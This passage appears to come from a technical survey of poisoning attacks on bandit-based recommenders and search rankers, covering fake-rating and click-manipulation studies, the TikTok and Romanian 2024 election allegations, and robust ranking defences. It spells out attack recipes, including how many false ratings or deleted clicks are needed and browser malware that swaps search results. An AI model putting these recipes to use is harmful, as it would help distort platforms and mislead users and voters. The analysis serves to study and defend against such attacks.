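In their 2026 follow-up on false records planted before launch, Zeng and colleagues calculate how an attacker should divide those records between praise for the target and bad ratings for its rivals. They cite researchers who observed Amazon sellers recruiting reviewers through private Facebook groups. The sellers refunded the purchase in exchange for a five-star review and sometimes also paid a commission.

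If genuine viewers almost never like the target, their ratings keep pulling its average down. To hold that average at a height ρ above the minimum for the whole run, the attacker needs false praise roughly in proportion to ρ × T. The number of bad ratings needed against the rivals is proportional to 1/ρ². The total number of false ratings therefore has the form aρ + b/ρ², which is smallest when the first term is twice the second, so in the smallest attack two thirds of the false ratings are praise.

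With K arms and ratings between 0 and 1, the total is about

3 × (9σ²(K − 1) × T² × ln T / 4)^(1/3)

For ten films, σ = ½ and a million records, this comes to about 124,000 false records, of which 82,000 give the target a high rating. An attacker would have to supply 12 per cent of all the learner's data.

The researchers tried this on MovieLens-25M, counting a rating of four stars or more as a 1. The target was *Glitter*, which had only 11 such ratings out of 669, and the rivals were the most frequently rated films. After the launch, UCB chose *Glitter* in every round of every run. Under an attack that only lowered the rivals' ratings, UCB still chose other films in nearly half of a million rounds, even though the attack intervened each time one appeared.

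Each film started with only five genuine ratings, and the learner treated all the old data as genuine. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether a larger genuine history would make the attack harder. A larger history would make the averages harder to move, but it would also reduce the learner's uncertainty, leaving the attacker less uncertainty to overcome.

### An attacker who cannot see the choices

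Both of these attackers rely on information about the learner's records. Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2021) showed in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that an attacker can succeed without seeing what the learner chooses. Their attacker sets the reward of every arm before each choice. It first sets all rewards to 0, then raises the target arm's reward to 1 while keeping the others at 0. Finally, it stops interfering, and all later rewards are genuine.

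In simulations with two arms and 50,000 rounds, the better arm had a true mean of 0.9 and the target arm 0.8. Against UCB and Thompson sampling, the attacker falsified the first 34 rounds using the first method and the next 66 using the second. The learner then almost never chose the better arm in the remaining 49,900 rounds, even though the attack had stopped. Against epsilon-greedy, the attacker used each method for 150 rounds.

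UCB's scoring rule explains why so few fake ratings are enough. In the version that Xu and colleagues use, an arm's score is its average reward plus a margin of √(ln T / N). The first phase gives each arm about 17 rewards of 0, so the better arm's score is √(10.8/17) = 0.798. In the second phase, the learner chooses the target and receives about 66 rewards of 1, which raises the target's average to 66/83, or 0.80. This is also the target's true mean, so genuine rewards do not lower the average later. The target's score therefore stays just above 0.80, higher than the better arm's score, which remains 0.798.

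Falsifying 100 rounds is far easier than adding 35,000 ratings, but this attacker has more power because it controls all the feedback from the first round and has no genuine history to outweigh. A group of fake users could match this only by supplying every response to the first hundred displays. The attacker also needs to know the target's mean, μ, or extend the first phase until it can estimate it. Against UCB, the number of falsified rounds is on the order of K ln T / μ², so a target with a mean of 0.08 instead of 0.8 could require about a hundred times as many.

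Xu and colleagues prove that for any learner that has sublinear regret and relies only on each arm's average and number of displays, there is a problem in which a sublinear number of falsified rounds makes regret grow in proportion to T. They describe Exp3, which does not work from plain averages, as robust in their setting, but Ma and Zhou took control of it.

The two results are compatible because the attackers have different powers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an attacker falsifies them in C rounds, the learner's true regret exceeds its apparent regret by at most 2C. Exp3 keeps its apparent regret low, so its true regret also stays low when C is small. Ma and Zhou's attacker acts after seeing each choice and falsifies a reward only when Exp3 picks a rival. An attacker who had to commit before seeing the choice would need to falsify the rival's reward in every round, and Xu and colleagues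 would count all of those rounds.

### New films, different viewers and filters

The MovieLens tests included no new films, and no film left the catalogue during a run. With the worked example's settings, only 104 false ratings of 0 would keep a new film's UCB score below 0.5 for 100,000 rounds. The site would not show the film during that time as long as some other film kept an average of at least 0.5. But an attacker protecting a target film would have to repeat this for every new rival. If the catalogue gained ten films a day, the attacker would need about 1,000 false ratings a day, so the total would grow linearly with time.

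The simulated viewers also all had the same tastes. Each film had one average rating, and a bad rating from any account lowered it for everyone. When a service instead predicts each person's preferences, a false profile affects some users' recommendations more than others'. Research on those systems usually limits the number of fake users. The tests in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) set the limit at 1 per cent, and each fake user could interact with as many items as an average real one. Some of the earlier attacks that the paper compares target the users who are easiest to influence. Zeng and colleagues' counts cannot be converted into a number of such fake users, because their model has no user identities.

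The learner in the 2025 study also accepts every record it receives. If a filter removed nine in ten false ratings at random, the attacker would need ten times as many, or about 38,600 for one rival in the worked example. Real filters look for patterns, and thousands of accounts giving the lowest rating to the same nine films would be an obvious one. Zeng and colleagues list filtering and auditing as future work, so their experiment measures how an unprotected learner behaves. It doesn't measure how much a platform catches in practice, a question that arose over coordinated accounts in Romania's 2024 presidential election.

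## TikTok and the Romanian presidential election of 2024

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, published *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), which describes a recommendation system that can respond to users' actions within minutes. The paper is relevant to the allegation that false accounts on TikTok helped Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate, win the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024.

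### How Monolith learns from its users

Monolith keeps one log of what users do, such as clicking or liking an item, and another of the features that describe each request. As in MSN's system, a program joins the two into training examples. Some actions, such as purchases, may come days after the request, so the program stores the waiting features on disk. Users ignore far more items than they click. The system therefore trains on only a sample of the ignored ones and corrects its predictions for the imbalance.

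Most of the model consists of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent individual users, items and other features. A neural network combines them into a prediction. One copy of the model learns continuously while another serves users. At intervals of minutes, the serving copy receives the embeddings that have changed, but it receives the network's weights only once a day because the weights change more slowly. If 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each change in a minute, the update is about 400 megabytes, whereas a whole model is usually several terabytes.

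In such a system, false likes could change a video's embedding, and so how it is recommended, within minutes. Monolith saves memory by leaving out users and items that appear only a few times. A fake account with little activity might therefore get no embedding of its own, but its likes could still affect the video's embedding.

Liu and colleagues tested frequent updates on a week of public click data from the advertising company Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days, then compared a version that kept learning during the last two days with one that did not. They measured AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one.

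| Time between updates | AUC with continued learning | AUC without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continued learning improved AUC by 14 to 18 per cent on each of seven days. The test measured how well the model predicted genuine behaviour, not how it coped with false actions. Liu and colleagues also found that the system could lose a day of updates on one server in a thousand with almost no harm, which they compare to losing the feedback of 15,000 users out of 15 million. But such a loss affects all content more or less equally, whereas a manipulation campaign concentrates on a few videos.

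The Monolith paper describes the system as part of a product called BytePlus Recommend and doesn't mention TikTok or bandit algorithms. It therefore doesn't establish that TikTok's feed used Monolith during the Romanian election, or that the feed used a bandit algorithm.

More direct evidence about the feed comes from an investigation into its effects on mental health. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published in November 2026, states that the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. According to Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026), the signals include views and likes, and time spent watching outweighs a user's request to see less of something. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok told Reuters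 the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements. If the Commission is right about the signals, fake views and likes could influence the feed whether or not it is a bandit algorithm.

### From the first round to the annulment

The campaign began on 25 October 2024, and Georgescu won the most votes in the first round on 24 November. He had risen from obscurity within a couple of weeks, according to *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025).

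Lefterescu (2026) reports in *România a cerut târziu reuniune cu giganții IT, prin intermediul CE* that Romania's broadcasting regulator complained to the European Commission on 26 November. The Commission asked TikTok for information three days later. On 5 December it ordered the company to preserve evidence, including data about its recommender and content moderation, according to EU Law Radar.

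In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing suspected manipulation and possible interference by a foreign state. Georgescu asked the European Court of Human Rights to suspend the ruling, but it refused. On 17 December the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok. Romania held a new election in May 2025.

The Romanian authorities sent the Commission intelligence documents soon after the first round, and later declassified material from their inquiry. Dumitrescu reports in *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover* that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the documents described massive disinformation campaigns on TikTok, amplified by bots.

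Goanta and colleagues use the authorities' claims and reporting by the Romanian news site Snoop to describe a coordinated network that produced false engagement and caused TikTok's search suggestions to point users towards Georgescu. Influencers also promoted political messages without disclosing that they were advertising, and people used TikTok's livestream gifts, which viewers pay for, to boost political content. Goanta and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The intelligence agencies did not explain clearly how they had investigated TikTok, and the journalists could collect data only from outside the company.

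The allegation combines four claims, and evidence for one does not establish the next. The claims are that false accounts existed, that they acted together, that they caused TikTok's recommender to show Georgescu's videos to more people, and that the added exposure changed votes.

### The accounts and their coordination

The best evidence that false accounts existed comes from TikTok, which reported a network of 27,217 accounts that used a seller of fake engagement to promote Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). The accounts posted comments on a large scale.

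Romania Insider dates this activity to December 2024, after the first round on 24 November. If the accounts behind the largest published figure started commenting then, they can't have affected the result that the court annulled. If December is when TikTok removed them, they may have been active earlier.

According to Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok după alegerile din România*, TikTok also said in April 2025 that it had removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians during 2024, and more than 5,500 pieces of election-related content since late October. These networks did not necessarily support Georgescu. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) cites separate research that identified thousands of bot-like accounts amplifying his campaign.

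The use of one supplier is good evidence that the 27,217 accounts acted together. Outsiders can't see who controls an account, so they look for matching behaviour. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) gives examples, with the candidates' names removed. In one group of 68 accounts, 21 had automatically generated names made up of "user" and a long number. Accounts in another group posted identical videos within five minutes of each other and linked to the same website. Genuine supporters are unlikely to show all these signs at once, though they may share a slogan or a video.

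Evidence of coordination isn't enough to identify who ordered it, because a company that sells comments can sell them to a candidate's campaign, a supporter or a foreign government.

### Who paid for the campaign

When the Commission opened its case, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of "serious indications that foreign actors interfered", according to The Diplomat's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024). Later reporting traced part of the promotion to a source inside Romania. Goanta and colleagues cite a 2025 Snoop article about a TikTok campaign by Romania's mainstream National Liberal Party that ended up supporting Georgescu.

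In one reported campaign, influencers promoted an ideal candidate without naming anyone. Commenters can attach any name to a video like that, so the person who pays for it may not be the one who benefits. The Snoop report weakens the case for a single foreign operation but doesn't rule out foreign involvement, because different people could have paid for the influencers, the livestream gifts and the false comments.

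Paid influencers also differ from fake accounts in the data they generate for a recommender. If real people watch a paid video to the end, the system receives accurate data about what they watched. This resembles Ma and Zhou's example of the seller who hands out coupons. Undisclosed payments may mislead voters and break advertising rules, but removing fake accounts would not solve that problem.

### Whether the recommender amplified the videos

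Snoop also reported that Georgescu got 4.5 million views in a day on a new account. TikTok may have recommended the videos widely because false accounts had engaged with them. Or false comments may have made real viewers curious enough to keep watching, so that the recommender responded to genuine behaviour. The videos might also have spread without any false engagement. Goanta and colleagues write that artificial engagement came first and organic engagement later, which fits either of the first two explanations.

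An earlier study shows why view counts can't establish whether TikTok systematically boosted videos on a topic. *#TulsaFlop* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2020) compared videos urging action against a rally for the U.S. president in Tulsa, Oklahoma, with other videos by the same users, more than 600 in all. One user with fewer than 20,000 followers had a video about the rally that got over 2 million plays, although none of that user's other videos had passed 100,000. In the study's statistical model, the extra plays were explained by higher engagement rather than by any systematic boost for videos about the rally.

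The same comparison would be less informative in Romania, where some of the engagement was allegedly false. A recommender with no bias toward Georgescu could still promote his videos if it counted false engagement as real interest. A model like the Tulsa one would correctly show that engagement explained the views, but not how much of that engagement came from real people.

It's also unclear how much the comments mattered to TikTok's ranking. The Commission's 2026 findings give views and likes as examples of signals, but the largest network posted comments. TikTok may also have ignored activity from accounts it already suspected. Timing could matter as much as volume, since Zeng and colleagues found in an experiment that the same false ratings worked far better early than at random times.

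TikTok's published response on Romania describes the networks and content it removed, its preparations for the election and its contacts with the authorities. Removal figures do not measure how many recommendations an account influenced before TikTok removed it. In February 2026 Regnier called the company "extremely cooperative" and said it was taking steps to address the Commission's concerns, according to AFP (2026).

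### Whether votes changed

None of this evidence measures an effect on votes. Georgescu's rapid rise is consistent with the allegation, but it could also have happened because a popular message reached voters through an unfamiliar channel. The court that annulled the election ruled on whether it had been fair and did not estimate how many people had changed their minds.

View counts are a poor substitute for such an estimate because they can include repeat views, false accounts, people who cannot vote and people who had already decided. Goanta and colleagues describe a study of the 2016 U.S. election that used voter registration records to measure how much false news people on Twitter had been exposed to. Even that study doesn't measure persuasion, because registration records don't show whom someone voted for. Researchers studying Romania would need to know who had seen the videos and how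 those people had intended to vote before seeing them.

Lefterescu reports that in December 2024 the Commission discussed signs that accounts in other EU countries had targeted Romanians abroad. If exposure differed between countries, researchers might be able to partly test its effect by comparing it with the votes cast in each. But Romanian communities also differ in age, work and politics, and any of these could affect the result.

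### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act, an EU law adopted in 2022, places special duties on very large online platforms, including TikTok. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks, such as harm to elections and public debate. They must consider how their recommender systems might contribute to these risks, and how someone might manipulate the service through inauthentic use. Article 35 requires them to act against the risks they find.

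These duties concern the platform's precautions. TikTok could break the law by failing to prepare for false accounts even if they had no effect on the feed, so a decision against TikTok would not by itself prove that false accounts had boosted Georgescu's videos. TikTok could also comply with the law if it had reasonable safeguards but some manipulation still succeeded.

The Commission is investigating how TikTok managed the risk of coordinated or automated manipulation of its recommender, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024). It is also examining TikTok's policies on political advertising and paid political content, and whether the company considered regional and linguistic features of national elections. The Commission can inspect premises, interview staff and request access to algorithms. It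 can accept binding commitments from TikTok or fine the company up to 6 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover.

The law sets no deadline for the investigation. On 8 October 2026 Regnier said that it was still under way, according to Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România*. The Commission was still analysing the Romanian documents, asking TikTok for information and using evidence from later elections elsewhere in Europe. The preliminary findings about mental health that followed in November are part of a separate case.

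### What researchers would need to see

Article 40 of the Act lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. They can apply through their own national regulator, but the regulator in the platform's home country, which for TikTok is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, has to make the formal request. TikTok can then ask for changes to the request. Goanta and colleagues describe a standoff in which platforms expect precise requests from researchers who can't know what data the platforms hold.

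Goanta and colleagues examined TikTok's research interface, which gives approved researchers some public data, and the personal records that users can download and donate. Neither of these existing sources contains the data they need on recommendations or moderation. The research interface returns only the "top" 1,000 comments, without defining "top", so it could miss much of a mass commenting campaign. A user's viewing history mixes videos from the For You feed with videos from friends and followed accounts. In October 2025 the Commission also issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access to public data, Ora de Sibiu reports.

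To test whether false accounts caused the recommender to promote Georgescu, researchers would need records that link what the accounts did to what TikTok then showed.

| Data | What researchers could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The time and source of each view, such as the For You feed or a search | whether the recommender supplied the view |
| The time of each like, comment and completed view, with a code for the account | whether recommendations rose before or after the false activity |
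| The accounts TikTok judged false, and when it began to ignore them | which false actions could have influenced the recommender |
| The scores of competing videos, and saved copies of the model | how the ranking would differ without the false actions |

The most direct test would be to remove the false actions, retrain the recommender and compare its recommendations with the original ones. Monolith saves a copy of its training model every day to recover from failures. If TikTok's election-period system did the same and the company kept the copies, its engineers could start retraining from one made before the false accounts became active. Outside researchers would probably need TikTok to run the test because such models are so large.

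Even then, the result would depend on how the test treated likes from real viewers. Suppose 1,000 false likes led TikTok to show a video to 100,000 people, and 5,000 of them liked it. Removing only the false likes would underestimate their effect, because the 5,000 genuine likes might not exist without them. Removing all 6,000 would overestimate the effect if some of the real viewers would have found the video anyway. In a future election, TikTok could avoid this problem by ignoring suspected false activity for a random half of users from the start, training a separate model for each half, and comparing what the two groups saw.

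## Search ranking that learns from clicks

People look mostly at the top search results, so a web page that ranks low collects few clicks, much as a new ad does. A search engine can explore by trying such a page in a higher position. Exploration is harder here than in the earlier cases because the engine picks a whole list at once and has to infer which results the user looked at before clicking or giving up.

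### Exploration at Microsoft and Yandex

*Evaluation of Explore-Exploit Policies in Multi-result Ranking Systems* (Yankov, Berkhin and Li, 2015) studies a map search engine that suggests up to five places as the user types. The cautious exploration rule could change only the last suggestion displayed, so a bad choice never displaced a good one from the top.

The three Microsoft researchers tested the rule on two months of logs rather than on live users. They simulated showing only two or three of the five logged suggestions and let Thompson sampling fill the last place from the rest. If the user had clicked the suggestion it picked, they counted a click for the rule. This method probably understates the benefit of exploration, because a suggestion tends to get more clicks when it moves up the list.

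The results depended on what counted as an arm. One version, with an arm for each original position in the list, soon settled on the highest position, stopped exploring and barely improved the ranking model. A second divided the existing model's scores, which run from 0 to 1, into a hundred equal intervals and treated each as an arm. With two suggestions displayed, a model trained on its data did about 1.5 per cent better than one trained without exploration. A model trained on exploration data from 50,000 queries was better than one trained on a million queries without exploration.

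Exploration increased clicks here, although it usually reduces them while it lasts. Over a million queries with two suggestions shown, the click-through rate rose by 0.5 percentage points with the score intervals, and by 0.8 with a third version that combined scores and positions. With three suggestions shown, the paper reports gains of 4.2 and 4.3 per cent. Those figures are probably ten times too high, because the paper also describes the gain as smaller than with two suggestions, and its chart's scale ends at 0.4 per cent.

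Yankov and colleagues did not consider false clicks, but in their design a false click would have two effects. A false click on a suggestion with a score of 0.605 would raise the estimate for every suggestion scored between 0.60 and 0.61, whatever the query, but only slightly, because thousands of genuine records share that interval. The click would also become a training example for the next ranking model, weighted by the sum of the candidates' scores divided by the score of the chosen one. If the candidates score 0.60, 0.45 and 0.40, a click on the first counts 2.4 times and a click on the last 3.6 times. As at MSN, false clicks carry the most weight on the options the system scores lowest, although Yankov and colleagues cap the weights.

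Vorobev, Lefortier and colleagues at the Russian search company Yandex combined bandit algorithms with the engine's normal ranking in *Gathering Additional Feedback on Search Results by Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015). According to a 2016 patent application that lists Vorobev and colleagues as inventors, the engine moves lower-ranked web pages, which may be new and have few clicks, to upper positions to find out how users respond. The application does not establish that the live engine worked this way.

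In *Selective Exploration of Commercial Documents in Web Search*, Yandex researchers Shishkin, Gladkikh and Vorobev also point out that exploration can distract and confuse people who expect a familiar result in its usual place, a problem that click counts can miss. They propose a bandit algorithm that takes this into account for commercial queries. Search engines therefore have reason to keep trials of new pages short, which leaves each page with few genuine clicks to offset false ones.

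### What a click reveals about the rest of the list

A *click model* is an assumption about how people read a list. In the *cascade model*, the user starts at the top and stops after clicking the first result that appeals. Each result has an *attraction rate*, the probability that a user who looks at it will click.

Suppose the first three results have attraction rates of 30, 20 and 10 per cent. Everyone looks at the first result, and 30 per cent click it. The other 70 per cent look at the second, and 20 per cent of them click it, which is 14 per cent of all users. The remaining 56 per cent look at the third, and 10 per cent of them click it, which is 5.6 per cent of all users. An engine that divided clicks by displays would therefore underrate the third result at 5.6 per cent. Dividing by the number of people who looked at it gives the correct 10 per cent.

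The same reasoning determines how a false visit affects the learner. Suppose the learner has recorded 100 looks at each of three results, with 30, 20 and 10 clicks respectively. One more visit changes its estimates as follows.

| False visit | First result | Second result | Third result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Click on the first | 30.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| No click | 29.7% | 19.8% | 9.9% |
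| Click on the third | 29.7% | 19.8% | 10.9% |

A click on the first result leaves the estimates for the other two unchanged, since the model assumes the user never reached them. A visit without a click lowers all three estimates. A click on the third result is the most useful to an attacker because it also counts as a rejection of the two results above it. If no genuine visits came in between, 21 such clicks would put the third result ahead of the first. It would take 29 false records if each affected only the third result, like a planted film rating.

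In the *position-based model*, the chance that a user looks at a result depends only on its position, and a user can click more than one result. If the chances are 95, 90 and 85 per cent for the three positions, the third result in the example gets a click in 8.5 per cent of searches. The click data don't show which results a particular user looked at, so the learner counts each one as seen with the average probability for its position. In this model, a false click on the first result also lowers the estimates for the other two, because the learner counts them as probably seen but not clicked.

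The models also differ in how the order of the list affects total clicks. In the cascade model, 49.6 per cent of users click something whichever of the three results comes first. Somebody who moved the third result to the top would increase the percentage of searches in which it is clicked from 5.6 to 10 without reducing the engine's total clicks. A guarantee of low regret would not prevent this, just as it would not prevent the favouritism between equal products that Ma and Zhou describe. In the position-based model, the same move would reduce total clicks by 15 per thousand searches.

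### Three studies of attacks on rankings

Bandit algorithms for ranking typically adapt the rules for choosing a single item. CascadeUCB1 gives each result a UCB score based on the number of times users looked at it, then shows the results with the highest scores. PBM-UCB does the same under the position-based model. BatchRank and TopRank work under a wider range of click models by sorting results into groups and splitting a group once there is strong enough evidence that its results differ.

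Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, alter the clicks that ranking systems learn from. (Jinhang Zuo is not the Zuo of the 2020 study of UCB.) Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models*, add an attack that changes the ranked list. Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir (2025), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank*, study attackers who never see other users' clicks.

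| Attack | Access | Algorithms in the tests | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | sees every list and click, and can rewrite clicks in any round | PBM-UCB | 40 to 50% below a simpler attack | target in the list |
| Wang and colleagues, list swapping | sees every list and can replace results on the user's screen | CascadeUCB1, CascadeKLUCB, PBM-UCB, BatchRank, TopRank | sublinear | target in first place |
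| Wang and colleagues, attack-then-quit | rewrites all clicks in an opening period | BatchRank, TopRank | sublinear | target in first place |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | supplies all clicks in an opening period | CascadeUCB1, PBM-UCB, CascadeKL-UCB, TS-Cascade | 11,265 or 12,811 of 500,000 rounds | three targets fill the list |

All three studies simulated users who behaved exactly as the click model assumes. The studies used film ratings from MovieLens, and the two from 2023 also used invented click rates. None used search logs, so the results apply to the algorithms and not to any working search engine.

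The 2018 attack on UCB could require a reward of −2.7, which no click can produce. Zuo and colleagues restrict the attacker to rewriting clicks in ways that leave the feedback valid. When the attacker cannot push a rival as far below the target as it wants, it maintains the last gap it achieved. They prove that deleting at most one click at a time is always enough to do this.

Under the cascade model, deleting a click on the first result can also count against the attacker's target, because the learner then treats every lower result as read and rejected. The attacker therefore moves the click to the next result it wants to favour, if there is one.

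The learner also has to fill the other places in the list, so an attacker who deletes clicks on everything except the target has to keep deleting them. In tests over 100,000 rounds, with lists of eight or ten results, this attack failed even though the number of deleted clicks grew linearly. The successful attack picks a few other results at random to accompany the target and leaves their clicks alone.

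In theory, the number of changes the attacker needs grows only with ln T, but the constants can be enormous. Suppose each list has three results, the two most attractive results have rates of 0.3 and 0.2, and the attacker aims for a gap of 0.1. The theorem for the cascade model then allows each unwanted result to appear about 230,000 times in a run of 100,000 rounds, which is no guarantee because the limit exceeds the number of rounds. The attack can need far fewer changes in practice. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran it on CascadeUCB1 for comparison, it needed 2,927 changes in 500,000 rounds.

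An attacker who does not know the ranking algorithm can promote a target result by deleting a random share of its rivals' clicks. If users click a rival 6 per cent of the time and the target 4 per cent, deleting a third of the rival's clicks makes the two look equal, and the attacker deletes somewhat more to allow for uncertainty. This works against any ranking algorithm that shows inferior results only about ln T times, but it requires tampering with more clicks than an attack designed for a particular algorithm.

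Wang and colleagues suggest that malware in a browser extension could replace the results a user sees, as in Liu and Lai's attack on systems that choose one item at a time. For lists of five, the attacker first adds nine web pages to the search engine's index, all less attractive than any genuine result. The four most attractive of these pages are meant to fill the list alongside the target. Whenever the engine lists any other result, the malware shows one of the five least attractive pages in its place. Users ignore that page, and the engine records that they ignored the result it had chosen.

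The clicks are genuine and fit whatever click model applies, so the attacker does not need to know the model. In tests with 50 items and lists of five, this attack put the target first against all five algorithms, but it was sometimes slow. Under the position-based model, BatchRank took about 60,000 rounds to rank the target above its companions.

As with Liu and Lai's attack, the malware would affect only the browsers it had infected, but the tests assume it reaches every user.

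TopRank and BatchRank are also vulnerable because they do not revisit some decisions. Once TopRank has enough evidence that one result beats all the others, it puts that result in a group by itself and stops comparing it with the rest. Wang and colleagues' attacker reports a click on the target whenever it appears and no clicks on anything else. By their formula, 51 lists containing the target are enough in a run of 100,000 rounds. The target appears in about one list in ten at first, so this takes about 510 rounds on average, and the attacker needs about 3,500 to be almost certain of success. The attacker can then stop, because the target stays on top and genuine clicks cannot bring it down.

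The UCB rules recover better from crude fraud. Wang and colleagues tried two simple attacks for comparison, each lasting 2,000 rounds. One deleted all clicks on results other than the target, and the other added a click on the target whenever it appeared. Neither kept the target at the top of the rankings produced by CascadeUCB1, CascadeKLUCB or PBM-UCB, because genuine clicks corrected the click estimates once the attacks stopped.

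Chattopadhyay and colleagues show how attackers can prevent that recovery when they see only the lists they receive, not what other users click or do. The method extends Xu and colleagues' attack on learners that choose one item at a time. In the main test, the learner chose three out of ten films, whose attraction rates ran from 0.336 down to 0.082. The attackers wanted it to show the fourth, seventh and tenth films.

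For the first 10,260 rounds, the attackers click nothing. Each film is viewed about 3,078 times without a click, which lowers every UCB score to 0.08. Over the next 1,005 rounds, the attackers click the three targets one after another, stopping once each has an average click rate just above 0.08. The targets' true click rates are all above 0.08, so genuine users keep their scores above that level. The other seven films stay below it and drop out of the list.

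Under the cascade model, 56 per cent of searches end in a click with the best list, compared with 28 per cent with the attackers' list. Regret over the run rose from 2,233 without an attack to 147,300 with one. The attacker who could see and rewrite every click caused almost the same regret with about a quarter of the manipulation, so seeing other users' clicks reduces the manipulation needed but is not essential.

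Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that groups of ordinary people could do this, and might use it to promote content that is socially useful but attracts few clicks. They point out that the attack takes up less than 3 per cent of all rounds. However, it has to take up all of the first 11,265 rounds. If genuine users made a quarter of the visits in that period, the most popular film would show an attraction rate of about 0.084, which is above the level to which the attackers must reduce it. A group would therefore need to supply more than three quarters of a new service's early traffic.

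As in Xu and colleagues' attack, unpopular targets are much harder to promote. For a target that appeals to 1 per cent of users, the first phase would last about 656,000 rounds, longer than the whole run.

### Click data at Google

None of this could affect a large search engine unless clicks influence its rankings. The best public evidence comes from *United States v. Google*, an American antitrust case. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in general search. He found that the company uses data about its users' behaviour at every stage of search, including ranking. According to his opinion, Google trains a ranking system called Navboost on 13 months of user data, an amount that Bing would need more than 17 years to collect.

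These findings are strong evidence that clicks affect Google's ranking, since they rest on internal documents and sworn testimony from Google's engineers. They do not show that Google chooses results in order to learn about them, so they do not support calling the system a bandit. The court considered the advantage that so much data gives Google over its rivals and did not rule on whether false clicks could change a result.

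Rankings based on little data would be the easiest to distort, as with new ads, so rare queries would be more vulnerable than common ones. If false clicks got past Google's filters, they could also remain in a 13-month window of training data long after the campaign ended.

### Whether false clicks have moved live rankings

The most direct public test was small. In *Queries & Clicks May Influence Google's Results More Directly Than Previously Suspected* (2014), Rand Fishkin, a co-founder of the marketing software company Moz, describes asking his Twitter followers to search Google for an obscure phrase and click on his blog post. About 200 people visited the post, and it rose from seventh place to first within a few hours.

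The timing makes it plausible that the clicks had an effect, but the evidence is weak. There was no comparison page without clicks, and the public appeal also produced searches, visits and mentions of the post that Google might have detected. The participants were real people using their own devices, so their clicks would be harder to filter out than automated traffic. One success with a rare phrase in 2014 is also little evidence of what would happen with ordinary queries today.

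Wang and colleagues cite press reports on sellers who manipulate Amazon's rankings. A 2019 BuzzFeed headline gives the price as $10,000 a month. Such payments are good evidence of demand for manipulation, but they do little to show that clicks change the rankings, because sellers can buy fake reviews and purchases at the same time and may not know which of them worked, if any did.

A convincing test would take a set of similar web pages, send false clicks to a random half and compare the rankings of the two halves over several weeks. An outsider could not do this without deceiving the search engine and its users. The engine's staff could run the test without affecting anybody by adding simulated clicks to a copy of the training data and ranking the same pages again. Without such results, the claim that false clicks have moved live search rankings is plausible but unproven.

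### Rankings that allow for fake users

*Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2021) considers the click farms that sellers hire to raise their products in the rankings. In the model, the platform cannot tell real customers from fake ones, so it cannot filter out the fakes. The paper shows that algorithms that work well with honest customers may settle on very poor rankings when fake customers are present.

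Golrezaei and colleagues propose comparing products in pairs and recording one as better only when the evidence is too strong for fake users to have produced. This is simplest if the platform knows how many fake users there are. If it doesn't, it runs several levels of learning with different degrees of caution and shares some conclusions between them. In both cases, the ranking provably converges to the best one.

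Guarding against fake clicks slows learning. Suppose customers click one product 5 per cent of the time and another 4 per cent. To rule out chance by the usual standard of two standard deviations, a platform would have to display each product about 3,400 times. To also rule out 100 fake clicks as the cause of the difference, it would have to display each about 18,000 times. The delay would occur even if there were no fake users, and it would hold back new products that deserved a better position.

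The guarantee also assumes that genuine customers' preferences stay the same while the platform learns, and it weakens as the number of fake users rises. It does not protect against a seller who can afford to buy a fixed share of all clicks for as long as the product is on sale.

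## Channel selection in cognitive radio

A cognitive radio looks for frequencies that are currently free and transmits on them. *Primary users* hold the licence for a channel, while *secondary users* have no licence and may use the channel only if they don't disturb the primary users. Abdolkhani and Hamouda (2025), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Access in Cognitive IoT Networks*, distinguish three types of access. Interweave access allows a secondary user to transmit only while the primary users are silent. Underlay access allows it to transmit at the same time as them if its interference stays below a limit. Overlay access allows it to transmit in return for helping the primary users, for example by relaying their signals.

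An attacker who wants to mislead a cognitive radio usually needs a transmitter instead of fake accounts.

### Why choosing a channel is a bandit problem

Testing a channel takes time and battery power, and a small radio can test only one or a few channels at once. It also doesn't know beforehand how busy each channel is. Choosing a channel is therefore a bandit problem, as Lai, El Gamal and colleagues showed in *Cognitive Medium Access* (2007).

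One model of channel selection divides time into slots. Each channel is free in any slot with a fixed but unknown probability. At the start of a slot, the radio tests one channel. If the channel is free, the radio sends a fixed number of bits, and if not, it waits for the next slot. A radio given these probabilities would always choose the channel most likely to be free.

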